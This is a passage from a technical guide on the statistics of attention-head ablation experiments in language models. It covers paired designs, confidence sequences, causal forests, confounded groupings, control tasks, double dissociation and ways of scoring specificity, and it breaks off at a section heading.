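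All these standard errors assume that the prompts are independent draws, but prompts made from templates often aren't. Suppose the 30 long-distance prompts come from five templates with six nouns each, and the correlation between effects within a template is 0.5. The variance of the mean is then $1 + (6-1) \times 0.5 = 3.5$ times what the simple formula gives, and the standard error rises from 0.11 to 0.20. The 30 prompts contain about as much information as nine independent ones. Adding templates would help a lot more than adding nouns to the same five, which would reduce the standard error very little.

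### Why each prompt should run in both conditions

Suppose the researcher copied the design of a clinical trial, ran 15 of the 30 long-distance prompts normally and ablated the head on the other 15. The logit difference varies a good deal between prompts for reasons unrelated to the head, say with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each condition. The standard error of the effect would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{15} + \frac{1.5^2}{15}} \approx 0.55$$

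instead of 0.11. With the same estimate of 0.9, the interval would run from −0.22 to 2.02, and the researcher couldn't even say whether the head helps.

The paired design does better because subtraction removes whatever makes a prompt easy or hard in both conditions. The variance of a difference is

$$\text{Var}(Y(1) - Y(0)) = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations in the two conditions and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With both standard deviations at 1.5, the example's standard deviation of 0.6 for the individual effects implies a correlation of 0.92. Reaching a standard error of 0.11 with one run per prompt would take 750 prompts and 750 runs. The paired design takes 30 prompts and 60 runs.

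The analysis also has to keep the pairs together. If the researcher runs all 30 prompts in both conditions but compares the two columns as if they came from different prompts, the calculated standard error is 0.39, more than three times too large.

### What 40 prompts can resolve

Mechanistic Validity's example command uses 40 prompts, so splitting them evenly into four groups puts ten in each. If the individual effects within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6, each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.19 and a 95% confidence interval of ±0.43. The 95% interval for the difference between two groups is ±0.56.

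The researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.8 at the 5% level. Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, and correcting for them raises the difference needed for the same chance to about 1.0. With 40 prompts, the researcher would probably detect a contrast as large as the one in the worked example, but would miss a difference half that size about two times in three, even without the correction.

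This matters most when the estimated effects are similar across groups. Mechanistic Validity treats a uniform effect across groups as a sign that the component is always active. With ten prompts per group, the true effects could differ quite a lot even if the test finds no significant difference, so a researcher who wants to claim uniformity should report the largest difference that the intervals allow.

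Drawing the 40 prompts at random makes estimates for rare groups less precise. If a tenth of the source is long-distance, the sample will contain four such prompts on average, and about 8% of samples will contain one or none. It's better to fix the number of prompts in each group and use weights afterwards to restore the natural mix. A group whose effects vary more should also get more prompts. In the worked example, using 60 long-distance and 30 adjacent prompts would have reduced the standard error of the difference from 0.116 to 0.095 while keeping the total at 90.

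For a model the size of GPT-2 Small, there is little reason to stop at 40 prompts. Using 100 prompts in each of the four groups would narrow the interval for a difference to about ±0.17 and would require 800 short runs per component.

### Adding prompts until the answer is clear

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. Running more prompts because the first interval was wide breaks this condition. A researcher who checks the result at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant difference will find one about 14% of the time when none exists, instead of 5%.

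Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts confidence sequences to interpretability experiments to deal with this. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every prompt, constructed so that with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true mean. The researcher can then look as often as they like and stop whenever they like. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version gives an interval of $\pm b_n$ after $n$ prompts:

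$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted error rate, 0.05 for 95% confidence, and $\delta_n$ is the share of it allotted to step $n$. The corresponding interval for a number of prompts fixed in advance uses $\delta$ in place of $\delta_n$. At 40 prompts, the fixed version gives ±0.21 and the sequence gives ±0.38, so allowing for repeated checks as prompts are added makes the interval considerably wider.

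Neither version accounts for how much the scores actually vary. Asiaee's preferred method tests each candidate value $m$ for the mean by imagining a gambler who bets on whether each new score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true mean, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. The method therefore discards every $m$ for which the gambler would have reached 20 times the stake. When the scores vary little, it discards wrong values of $m$ after fewer scores.

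Asiaee tested both methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small. The score was the share of the normal logit difference recovered by restoring a set of heads in a corrupted prompt. For a set of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 samples to establish that the average share was at least 0.90, and the simple method needed 1,875. The choice of interval can also determine whether a difference is distinguishable from zero. The estimated difference between two simplified versions of an image classifier, run on the same inputs, was −0.033. The simple interval of ±0.067 includes zero, but the betting interval of ±0.016 doesn't.

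These guarantees require a bounded score, and a raw logit difference is unbounded. Asiaee suggests clipping, which replaces any value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself, and his recovery score clips negative values to 0. Clipping at 0 would be a mistake for conditional effects because it hides any harm the component does. In the adjacent group of the worked example, effects scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. If they follow a normal distribution, clipping the negative ones to 0 would raise the average effect from 0.0 to 0.12. Clipping at −3 and 3 avoids this, but a simple fixed interval for 30 prompts would then be ±1.5, which is too wide to be useful. The practical options are a betting interval with symmetric limits or an ordinary t-interval with the number of prompts fixed in advance.

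Testing many components requires a further correction. Asiaee's simplest option is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of components. If a researcher scanned all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and reported the best one, this correction would widen the long-distance interval in the worked example from ±0.22 to ±0.44. An estimated effect of 0.9 would still be clearly distinguishable from zero, but one of 0.3 no longer would be.

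### Causal forests and searching for groups

So far the researcher has chosen the groups in advance. To discover which features matter, Mechanistic Validity's script fits a causal forest. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed this method for fields such as medicine and marketing. They were concerned that researchers search through subgroups and report only those with extreme effects. Clinical protocols prevent this by requiring researchers to name the subgroups beforehand, but this rule makes it hard to find strong variation that nobody expected.

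A causal forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree takes a random part of the data and splits it repeatedly by feature values, such as whether the distance is above two words or the prompt is longer than eight words, until each final group, called a leaf, is small. Within a leaf, the estimated effect is the mean outcome of the treated units minus the mean outcome of the untreated ones. The forest averages these estimates over all its trees. To interpret the estimates as treatment effects, Wager and Athey assume that among units with the same features, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes, and that both treated and untreated units exist near every combination of features.

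Wager and Athey needed this machinery because their data contain no individual effects on which to train a prediction method. In an ablation study, step 4 has already computed them, so an ordinary regression with the individual effect as its outcome is enough:

$$\tau_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $D_i$ is 1 for long-distance prompts and 0 for adjacent ones. In the worked example, $\beta_0$ is 0.0 and $\beta_1$ is 0.9, the same as the group comparison. Distance in words could replace $D_i$, and an ordinary random forest could replace the straight line if the effect doesn't change steadily with distance.

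Using the individual effects also preserves the precision gained by pairing. With the standard deviations used above, the estimate for a leaf with ten prompts has a standard error of 0.19. If each prompt had run in only one condition, with five prompts in each, the standard error would be 0.95.

Predicted effects are also easier to check for prompts than for patients. Wager and Athey note that researchers generally can't test predicted effects on held-out patients. With prompts, researchers can fit the effect model on one half, predict the effects on the other half, and compare the predictions with the ablation's measured effects.

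Even when each individual effect is computed exactly, searching through many features can turn up a difference that is due to chance. Suppose a head's effect is unrelated to any of the features, and its individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.6. A researcher takes 40 prompts and tests 20 independent yes-or-no features, each of which divides the prompts in half. The chance that at least one gives a significant difference at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, and the largest difference will typically be around 0.4. The error comes from using the same prompts both to choose the feature and to measure the difference.

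Wager and Athey's remedy is a condition they call honesty, which lets a tree use a unit's outcome either to decide where to split or to estimate the effect in a leaf, but not both. One way to meet this condition is to divide each tree's data in half and use one half for each purpose. The forest draws a new division for every tree, so it can still use every unit for both purposes, in different trees.

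Their theorem on valid intervals also covers honest regression forests, so it would apply to computed individual effects. But the theorem describes what happens as the data grow without limit, and it assumes that the features are continuous and that the average effect changes smoothly with them. Forty prompts is a small sample, and distances of zero, three or five words are not continuous. New prompts are usually easy to produce in this setting, so the simplest valid procedure is to search one set of prompts for interesting groups, write the groups down and measure their effects on a fresh set.

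*HTE I*, a tutorial chapter on varying treatment effects, recommends the same division and a correction for multiple tests when several groups remain. Its example, a survey experiment on the wording of a question about welfare spending, compares the effect at seven levels of political opinion with the effect at a baseline level. One of the seven differences has a p-value of 0.029, which the Bonferroni correction raises to 0.205. The chapter recommends the Romano–Wolf correction over Bonferroni because it accounts for the correlation between the tests and so discards fewer real differences.

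*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* uses sample splitting when choosing components. It ranked the 144 heads on one set of prompts and measured them again on another, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.974. This suggests that average effects are stable on a simple copying task. Differences between groups are likely to be less stable because they are usually smaller and estimated from fewer prompts.

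### When the grouping feature goes with something else

In the worked example, the effect within each group is causal because the researcher switched the head on and off. The difference between the groups may not be caused by distance, because the researcher didn't change the distance in any prompt and only compared prompts that already differed in distance. Those prompts also differ in other ways. For example, long-distance prompts tend to be longer overall.

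Suppose the head responds only to length, with an average effect of 1.0 on long prompts and zero on short ones. If 27 of the 30 long-distance prompts are long and all 60 adjacent prompts are short, the group means are 0.9 and 0.0. The table looks the same as before, even though distance has no effect. Adding length to the regression would help in principle, but only the three long-distance prompts that are short could distinguish an effect of length from an effect of distance. An automatic search doesn't solve this problem, and *HTE I* warns that a tree may split on a feature only because it is correlated with the one that matters.

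One remedy is to match the groups on the other features. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words. Rare words also tend to be longer and more often capitalised, so the researchers used only lowercase words and gave each frequency band the same distribution of word lengths. This left 703 words in each of four bands. They had to leave the rarest band out of the main comparison because it had only 97 lowercase words, and including it would have shrunk all the others. Matching is also limited to features that researchers have thought of.

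Minimal pairs are a stronger remedy. The researcher writes two versions of the same prompt that differ in the feature of interest and as little else as possible:

| Prompt | Words between noun and verb | Total words |
|---|---|---|
| Near the old cabinet the keys | 0 | 6 |
| The keys near the old cabinet | 4 | 6 |

Both versions contain the same words and call for "are". For each pair $j$, the researcher computes the head's effect on both versions and subtracts:

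$$\delta_j = \tau_j^{\text{far}} - \tau_j^{\text{near}}$$

This takes four runs per pair. The average of $\delta_j$ estimates how much the rewriting changes the head's effect, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $\delta_j$ divided by the square root of the number of pairs. The estimate is causal because the researcher made the change, but it covers the whole rewriting, which also puts a singular noun just before the verb. A third version that ends in "cabinets" would show whether the head responds to the distance or to the misleading noun.

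Makou and colleagues built a task using pairs of prompts that differ only in a single-token opening cue. With one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a query and copy what followed it, and with the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer memorised in training. Seven of the ten small transformers they trained learned both rules. In six of these seven, ablating the attention heads in the last three of the four layers impaired copying but left memorised answers intact, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. Because only the cue differed between the prompts in a pair, no other feature of the prompts could explain the difference in effects.

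Prompts this controlled may be unlike anything the model normally reads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tests whether results from such prompts carry over to ordinary language. It varies the number and order of two symbols in otherwise fixed prompts and selects the heads that influence how the counts affect the answer. It then ablates eight heads, selected using only the symbolic prompts, and tests the model on ordinary-language questions about which of two states has more reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points when random sets of eight heads from the same layers were ablated. A researcher studying distance could similarly measure the effect first in minimal pairs and then in sentences from a corpus.

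### How much effects vary between samples and inputs

The standard deviations in the worked example are invented, but Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) report real ones in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt and measured the exact effect on each prompt, both for IOI and for a task where the model must complete a date with a later year. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. For such a connection, the average over 40 prompts would have a standard error of about 8% of the effect, and the average over ten about 16%.

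Those errors are tolerable, and smaller than in the worked example, where the overall standard deviation is twice the mean. They grow when researchers save time by estimating effects from gradients instead of running each intervention. With edge attribution patching, a common approximation of this kind, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. This is a good reason to compute conditional effects by actual ablation once a scan has narrowed down the candidates.

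Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's causal effect is a "volatile random variable" and not a fixed property. "Volatile" is perhaps too strong for the exact effects. Each one is repeatable, so the spread among them reflects real differences between prompts, and a well-chosen grouping feature should account for some of it. How much is an open question, since Méloux and colleagues leave decomposing the variance to future work.

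They also show how variation between prompts affects which components are chosen. They resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times (the bootstrap) and searched for a circuit each time. On average over three models and three tasks, 56% of the connections that appeared in either of two such circuits appeared in both. The figure was 79% with newly generated datasets and 80% with paraphrased prompts. Surprisingly, new data gave more stable results than resampled data, perhaps partly because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so each search had fewer distinct prompts. Small errors in an average also matter more when a component lies near the cut-off for inclusion.

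They advise routinely reporting stability under the bootstrap, and tentatively suggest a minimum of 80% overlap for calling a circuit stable. For conditional effects, the researcher would resample whole prompts, so that each prompt's intact and ablated runs stay together, and repeat every later step, including any search for groups.

Makou and colleagues' main experiment shows what can go wrong when researchers search for important components separately in each group. In the task, the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must copy the next word. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In each model, they extracted three circuits for each of four word-frequency bands and three for a mixed control condition, which made 75 circuits in total. Circuits from different bands overlapped less than repeated circuits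 from the same band. The gap was small (0.013 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1) but statistically reliable in all five models. Someone comparing the lists of connections could have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also raised accuracy in the other bands. Makou and colleagues added these connections to the core that all conditions shared and recorded the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band where they had found the connections and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. Most of these connections were chance results of the search, since 87% to 93% of them appeared in only one of three repeated extractions.

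The small home advantage that remained was statistically significant under resample ablation but not under mean ablation, and it nearly disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near chance, which left little room for a difference to appear. The experiment could also have missed very small effects, so a claim of uniform effects should include how small an effect the experiment could detect. Makou and colleagues calculate that theirs had an 80% chance of detecting a home advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model.

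They repeated the comparison on SVA with three length-matched frequency bands. The home advantage was between 0.002 and 0.019, and only one model's advantage remained significant after correction for testing five models. Results from the same batch were not independent, so they compared the observed advantage with its value under each of the 216 ways of exchanging the band labels within batches. A researcher with several prompts per template can use the same kind of test, exchanging group labels only within templates.

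The researcher should choose a component first and then estimate the effect of that same component in every group. If they instead search for the best components in each group and compare the lists, they will mistake some of the noise in the search for a difference between the groups.

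## Choosing control tasks and baselines

A component can have a large, precisely estimated effect on a task because the model needs it for almost everything. The head in the SVA example might matter whenever a task requires information from several words back. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to ablate it on a second task.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I3 — Specificity* calls a component that many computations pass through a "hub". Such components seem to exist. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt, which suggests a general-purpose role.

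Researchers who test only one task can easily mistake a hub for a specialist. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that ablating heads that attend to the previous token lowered IOI accuracy by 82 percentage points in one model. But many tasks depend on which token came before, so researchers can't conclude from this drop alone that the heads are specific to IOI.

### How close the control task should be

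Mechanistic Validity's selectivity criterion (E3) calls for a control task that is related to the target task but has a different computational structure, and that the intact model performs about as well as it performs the target task. For IOI, it suggests SVA or Greater-Than (completing a date with a later year). The task specificity criterion (C3) calls for an "unrelated" task instead, but it also suggests Greater-Than, so the two criteria differ mostly in wording.

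A control task related to the target task is better than an unrelated one because it rules out more explanations. Suppose ablating a head lowers the IOI logit difference. The table lists four things the head might be doing and whether, in each case, ablating it would also affect the three possible controls. The modular arithmetic prompts are completed with a remainder, as in "(17 + 9) mod 5 =". The single-name prompts contain only one name, as in "Mary was thirsty, so the waiter gave a drink to".

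| What the head might do | Modular arithmetic | SVA | Single-name prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support nearly all computation (a hub) | Effect | Effect | Effect |
| Carry information from earlier nouns | None | Effect | Effect |
| Copy any name in the prompt | None | None | Effect |
| Pick the name that is not repeated | None | None | None |

IOI and SVA both require the model to use an earlier noun and ignore a distracting one ("John" or "cabinet"). If ablating the head leaves SVA intact, the researcher can set aside the first two explanations. Modular arithmetic has no nouns to carry forward, so at best it can show that the head isn't a hub. It may not even show that, because a model as small as GPT-2 Small probably can't do modular arithmetic, and ablating a hub can't damage an ability the model lacks.

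The closer control tests whether the head copies names in general, which SVA leaves open. An effect on the closer control would mean that "IOI head" is too narrow a description, not that the head is a hub. Li and Subramani cite an earlier finding that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects. The same circuit could therefore look specific against SVA and much less specific against the colour task. It seems best to run both a close and a more distant control, and to state which explanation each is meant to exclude.

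Another way to get a close control is to keep the input the same and change the task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, asked five models either to calculate an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" or to spell it out in words. The circuits for the two tasks differed. If a component affects calculation but not spelling out, its effect can't be a response to numbers and operators as such, because both tasks contain them.

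### Room to fall

Performance on the control task must have room to fall. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by exactly 2.0 on every prompt in both tasks, and the researcher counts an answer as correct if its logit is higher than the chosen wrong answer's.

| | Intact logit differences | Ablated logit differences | Mean effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.0, 1.5, 2.5, 3.0 | −1.0, −0.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 2.0 | 100% to 50% |
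| SVA | 4.0, 5.0, 6.0, 7.0 | 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 | 2.0 | 100% to 100% |

Removing the head lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on both IOI and SVA, so its effect isn't specific to IOI. The effect looks perfectly specific when measured by accuracy, which falls by 50 points on IOI and doesn't change on SVA. This is a ceiling effect, because the SVA logit differences start so far above the threshold for a correct answer that losing 2.0 never pushes one below it. Choosing a control with the same baseline accuracy wouldn't have helped, since both tasks start at 100%. The researcher needs to match the intact model's logit differences, for example by choosing harder SVA prompts.

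The opposite problem is a control task that the model barely performs. In Li and Subramani's experiments, Gemma 2 2B Instruct had a baseline accuracy of 100% on IOI and 57% on Boolean logic. An ablation that destroyed both abilities would lower accuracy by 100 points on IOI and 57 on Boolean logic, so it would appear to affect IOI more.

Dividing each loss by the task's baseline corrects for this but can exaggerate small effects. Kisako and colleagues divide by the gap between the model's scores on normal and corrupted prompts, and warn that a small gap inflates the result. A change of 0.3 is 10% of a gap of 3.0 but 60% of a gap of 0.5. The raw values are therefore worth reporting too.

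An ablation can be applied at the same strength to both tasks and still use a different replacement value for each. Li and Subramani take the average from corrupted prompts of the task they are scoring. Using an average over IOI prompts in an SVA test would insert information about names into a sentence about keys, and the resulting damage could make a specialised head look like a hub.

### Two comparisons called specificity

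Researchers use "specificity" in two senses. One compares a component's effects on two tasks. The other compares the component's effect on one task with the effects of randomly chosen components on the same task.

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses "specificity" for a random baseline. Khadka trained a program to remove connections from GPT-2 Small until only a small circuit remained, then replaced each circuit with a random set of connections of the same size. The random sets scored 0.00 on all seven behaviours that the program had not seen in training, including SVA. Zero is the best possible result in his specificity column, but a difference of zero between on-task and off-task effects would mean no specificity. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) similarly calls an IOI effect "circuit-specific" because ablating the top head of Qwen2.5-7B caused 89.6% damage and ablating a random middle-layer head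 caused none.

Neuropsychologists have separate terms for these questions. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies (2010) discusses a 1955 paper by Hans-Lukas Teuber and distinguishes localisation from dedication. A function is localised in an area if no other area is involved in it, and an area is dedicated to a function if it is involved in no other function. As an example, Davies quotes Karl Lashley's work on rats, in which injury to the visual cortex abolished the ability to discriminate brightness and injury elsewhere did not. But the rats lost a learned maze route after destruction of the visual cortex or any other area of equal size. Brightness discrimination was therefore localised in the visual cortex, but the visual cortex was not dedicated to it.

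A random baseline tests localisation and a control task tests dedication. The invented effects below show why a researcher needs both.

| | Candidate on IOI | Candidate on SVA | Random head on IOI | Random head on SVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fragile target task | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Specialised head | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Intervening on a hub head, which affects many tasks, damages indirect object identification (IOI) much more than intervening on a random head, so only the result on subject-verb agreement shows that the hub isn't specific to IOI. If the target task is fragile, the candidate head looks specialised until the researcher finds that intervening on any other head damages IOI nearly as much.

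Li and Subramani ran both comparisons on the same circuits and got very different results. For circuits from one of their search methods, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and the difference averaged 56% of baseline accuracy. Yet for these same circuits, the gap between own-task and other-task damage was 0.7 points, as reported earlier. The circuits contained components that mattered a great deal, but these were mostly the same for every task. A study that used only the random baseline could have wrongly concluded that all six circuits were task-specific.

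AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) also used a random baseline in *The LLM Language Network*. Following a procedure that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain, they gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They called the units that responded most strongly to sentences relative to non-words the model's "language network". In ten models, they ablated units from this network, amounting to between 0.125% and 1% of all units, and measured performance on three language benchmarks. As a control, they ablated three random sets of the same size.

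Ablating 0.125% of the units had a large effect when they were language units (a Cohen's d, or standardised difference, of 0.8) and a small effect when they were random units (0.1). The same approach worked less reliably for other abilities, identifying specialised units for reasoning in three models and for social inference in four.

This is good evidence that language performance depends on those units more than on others. It doesn't show that the units serve only language, because all three benchmarks test language. After losing 1% of its units in this way, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with a string of repeated "fool". A model in that state would presumably fail any test it had to answer in words. Scores on some tasks in one of the benchmarks fell much less than on others, and AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that those tasks may rely on other units. A floor effect would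 produce the same pattern if the models were already near chance on those tasks.

The choice of random components affects how demanding the test is. Matching only their number gives the weakest test, because most heads do little on any given task. Li and Subramani also match the type of component, and *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* draws random heads from the same layers as the candidates. In one of its models, ablating five heads that attend to the repeated name lowered IOI accuracy by 32 points, while ablating the matched random heads raised it by 5. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a baseline of the units least active during the task.

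One random head is not enough for a baseline, because ablating a candidate no different from the heads in the random pool would still do more damage than ablating one of them half the time. It would do more damage than ablating any of 19 randomly drawn heads only one time in 20. If researchers picked the candidate for its large effect on IOI, they also have to make the comparison on prompts they didn't use to pick it.

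### Single and double dissociation

Suppose the candidate passes the random baseline, and ablating it lowers IOI but not SVA. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a single dissociation: a patient fails one task and performs another normally. (Mechanistic Validity uses the term more loosely, for any deficit after a lesion. By that definition, an ablation study with only one task could report one.)

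A single dissociation may mean only that one task is harder. Davies quotes an example from Tim Shallice, in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. Reading rare words demands more of the same system, so the example isn't evidence that the brain has a separate system for each. Language models show similar patterns. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell to zero under nearly every ablation of a group of components in two models. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell by less than 6% under most of them. Someone who had tried only one of these ablations could have mistaken the ablated components for a mathematics module.

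Teuber's remedy was double dissociation, in which a second patient with damage elsewhere shows the reverse pattern. Patient HM could repeat a short list of digits but couldn't form new long-term memories. Patient KF struggled to repeat two digits but learned new material normally. If both tasks relied on a single memory system and long-term memory were the harder task, KF should have failed at it too.

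The reverse pattern has to meet a stricter condition than it may seem. Suppose IOI and SVA both depend on one shared system. IOI performance declines steadily with damage, while SVA holds up at first and then collapses. Ablating a small set of components, A, and a larger set, B, could then give these losses:

| | Loss on IOI | Loss on SVA |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate set A | 40% | 5% |
| Ablate set B | 80% | 90% |

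Ablating set A hurts IOI more than SVA, and ablating set B hurts SVA more than IOI, which suggests that each set is specific to one task, even though B damages IOI twice as much as A does. Shallice's stricter condition rules this case out by comparing the two ablations on the same task. A must damage IOI more than B does, and B must damage SVA more than A does. If more damage never improves performance, different amounts of damage to one shared system can't meet this condition, because the ablation that damaged the system more would be at least as bad for both tasks.

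Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that the tasks use separate modules. Davies describes two modules that both tasks need, where one task relies more on the first module and the other relies more on the second. Partial damage to each module then produces a double dissociation. He also repeats Shallice's example of two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each can see where the other can't, although the cells involved do the same kind of work and aren't organized into separate units. Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports the hypothesis of separate modules only if that hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals.

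His two-module explanation applies less easily to ablating whole components, because removing a component that both tasks need should impair both. It is more plausible for ablating neurons, because removing a few hundred neurons from an MLP block damages only part of the block. Two sets of neurons in the same block could therefore be doubly dissociated even though both tasks depend on the block as a whole.

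### Ablating several sets on several tasks

With more than two tasks, researchers can arrange the results in a matrix. Each row is a set of components to ablate, each column is a task, and the entry $D_{ij}$ is the loss on task $j$ after ablating set $i$. If every set serves its own task, the large values lie on the diagonal. According to Mechanistic Validity, a row of large values points to a shared resource, and a column of large values may mean that many components contribute to the task. As the GSM8K results suggest, such a column may also mean that the task is fragile. For two tasks, Shallice's condition is

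$$D_{11} > D_{21} \quad \text{and} \quad D_{22} > D_{12}$$

Both inequalities compare values within a column, where the task is the same, so its difficulty cancels out. Comparisons within a row use the same ablated set, so its size cancels out. Li and Subramani's 0.7-point gap is a column comparison, so differences in task difficulty can't explain it.

The eleven cells that Mechanistic Validity leaves empty in its IOI matrix still seem to be empty for GPT-2 Small, but other studies have made related comparisons. Li and Subramani tested IOI circuits against five other tasks in five newer models, but did not include SVA. Kisako and colleagues compared SVA with arithmetic in five models. They kept one task's circuit running and disrupted everything else, which tests whether the circuit can support another task rather than whether that task needs it.

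The largest matrix comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which covers 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons and tested the effect of ablating them on each of the other 45 tasks, which gives 2,070 combinations. Average baseline accuracy was between 81% and 85% in each of the four domains. Ablation reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5% when they came from different ones.

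| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The pattern held in both rows and columns, so neither fragile tasks nor unusually damaging sets of neurons can easily explain it. However, it shows specificity to a domain rather than a single task. Neurons selected for SVA would probably look highly specific if the control were arithmetic, and much less specific if it were another grammar task.

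Smaller matrices show less tidy patterns. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) tested components for country facts, translation and changing verb forms. Ablating the country components mostly left accuracy on the other tasks near 100%, but ablating the verb components lowered accuracy on every task, in some cases to between 62% and 73%. A researcher who tested only the country components would have judged the method too favourably.

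*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) combines control tasks with a random baseline. It ablates components for grammatical rules based on sentence structure, components for artificial rules based on word position, and random components. In English, ablating the first two sets had significantly different effects on the structural task (p < 0.001) but not on the positional one (p = 0.73). The English results therefore show only half of a double dissociation, even though the structural components differed from random ones on both tasks.

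A useful matrix for IOI in GPT-2 Small would need little compute. A researcher could ablate the IOI heads, a set of SVA heads and 20 matched random sets, and score each ablation on IOI, SVA and the single-name prompts. With 100 prompts per task, and one run of each prompt on the intact model, this would take 6,900 short runs.

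## Computing and reading a specificity score

Comparing a component's effects on two tasks is the same operation as comparing its effects in two input groups. Suppose a researcher puts the indirect object identification (IOI) prompts and the subject-verb agreement (SVA) prompts into one set and lets the feature $W$ be the task. If the claim is that a head serves IOI, the on-task and off-task effects are two conditional average treatment effects:

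$$\tau_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid W = \text{IOI}], \qquad \tau_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid W = \text{SVA}]$$

The paired runs, standard errors and tests for a difference between groups all carry over to groups from different tasks, but the outcome is harder to carry over. Within SVA, every prompt used the same measure, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Across tasks, one group's outcome is a logit difference between two names and the other's is a logit difference between two verb forms, so the researcher has to argue that a unit on one scale is equivalent to a unit on the other.

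### Share, ratio and difference

There are three common ways to combine the two effects:

$$\text{difference} = \tau_{\text{on}} - \tau_{\text{off}}, \qquad \text{ratio } r = \frac{\tau_{\text{on}}}{\tau_{\text{off}}}, \qquad \text{share } s = \frac{\tau_{\text{on}}}{\tau_{\text{on}} + \tau_{\text{off}}}$$

Mechanistic Validity's specificity script computes the share. If both effects are positive and on the same scale, dividing the top and bottom of the share by $\tau_{\text{off}}$ turns it into a function of the ratio:

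$$s = \frac{\tau_{\text{on}} / \tau_{\text{off}}}{\tau_{\text{on}} / \tau_{\text{off}} + 1} = \frac{r}{1 + r}, \qquad r = \frac{s}{1 - s}$$

The invented hub and specialised head from the previous section give these scores:

| | Effect on IOI | Effect on SVA | Difference | Ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Specialised head | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 18 | 0.95 |

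Equal effects on both tasks give a difference of 0, a ratio of 1 and a share of 0.5. A share of 0.5 therefore means no specificity, although it is easy to misread as "half specific".

The share and the ratio contain the same information, but neither determines the difference. Effects of 4.0 and 1.0 have the same ratio as effects of 0.04 and 0.01, but the differences are 3.0 and 0.03. The difference also has a direct interpretation that the ratio lacks when the outcome is a logit difference, which is the logarithm of the odds of the right answer against the wrong one. The specialised head multiplies those odds by $e^{1.8}$, about 6.0, on IOI and by $e^{0.1}$, about 1.1, on SVA. The first factor is $e^{1.7}$, about 5.5, times the second, and 1.7 is the difference between the effects.

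### The cut-offs on one scale

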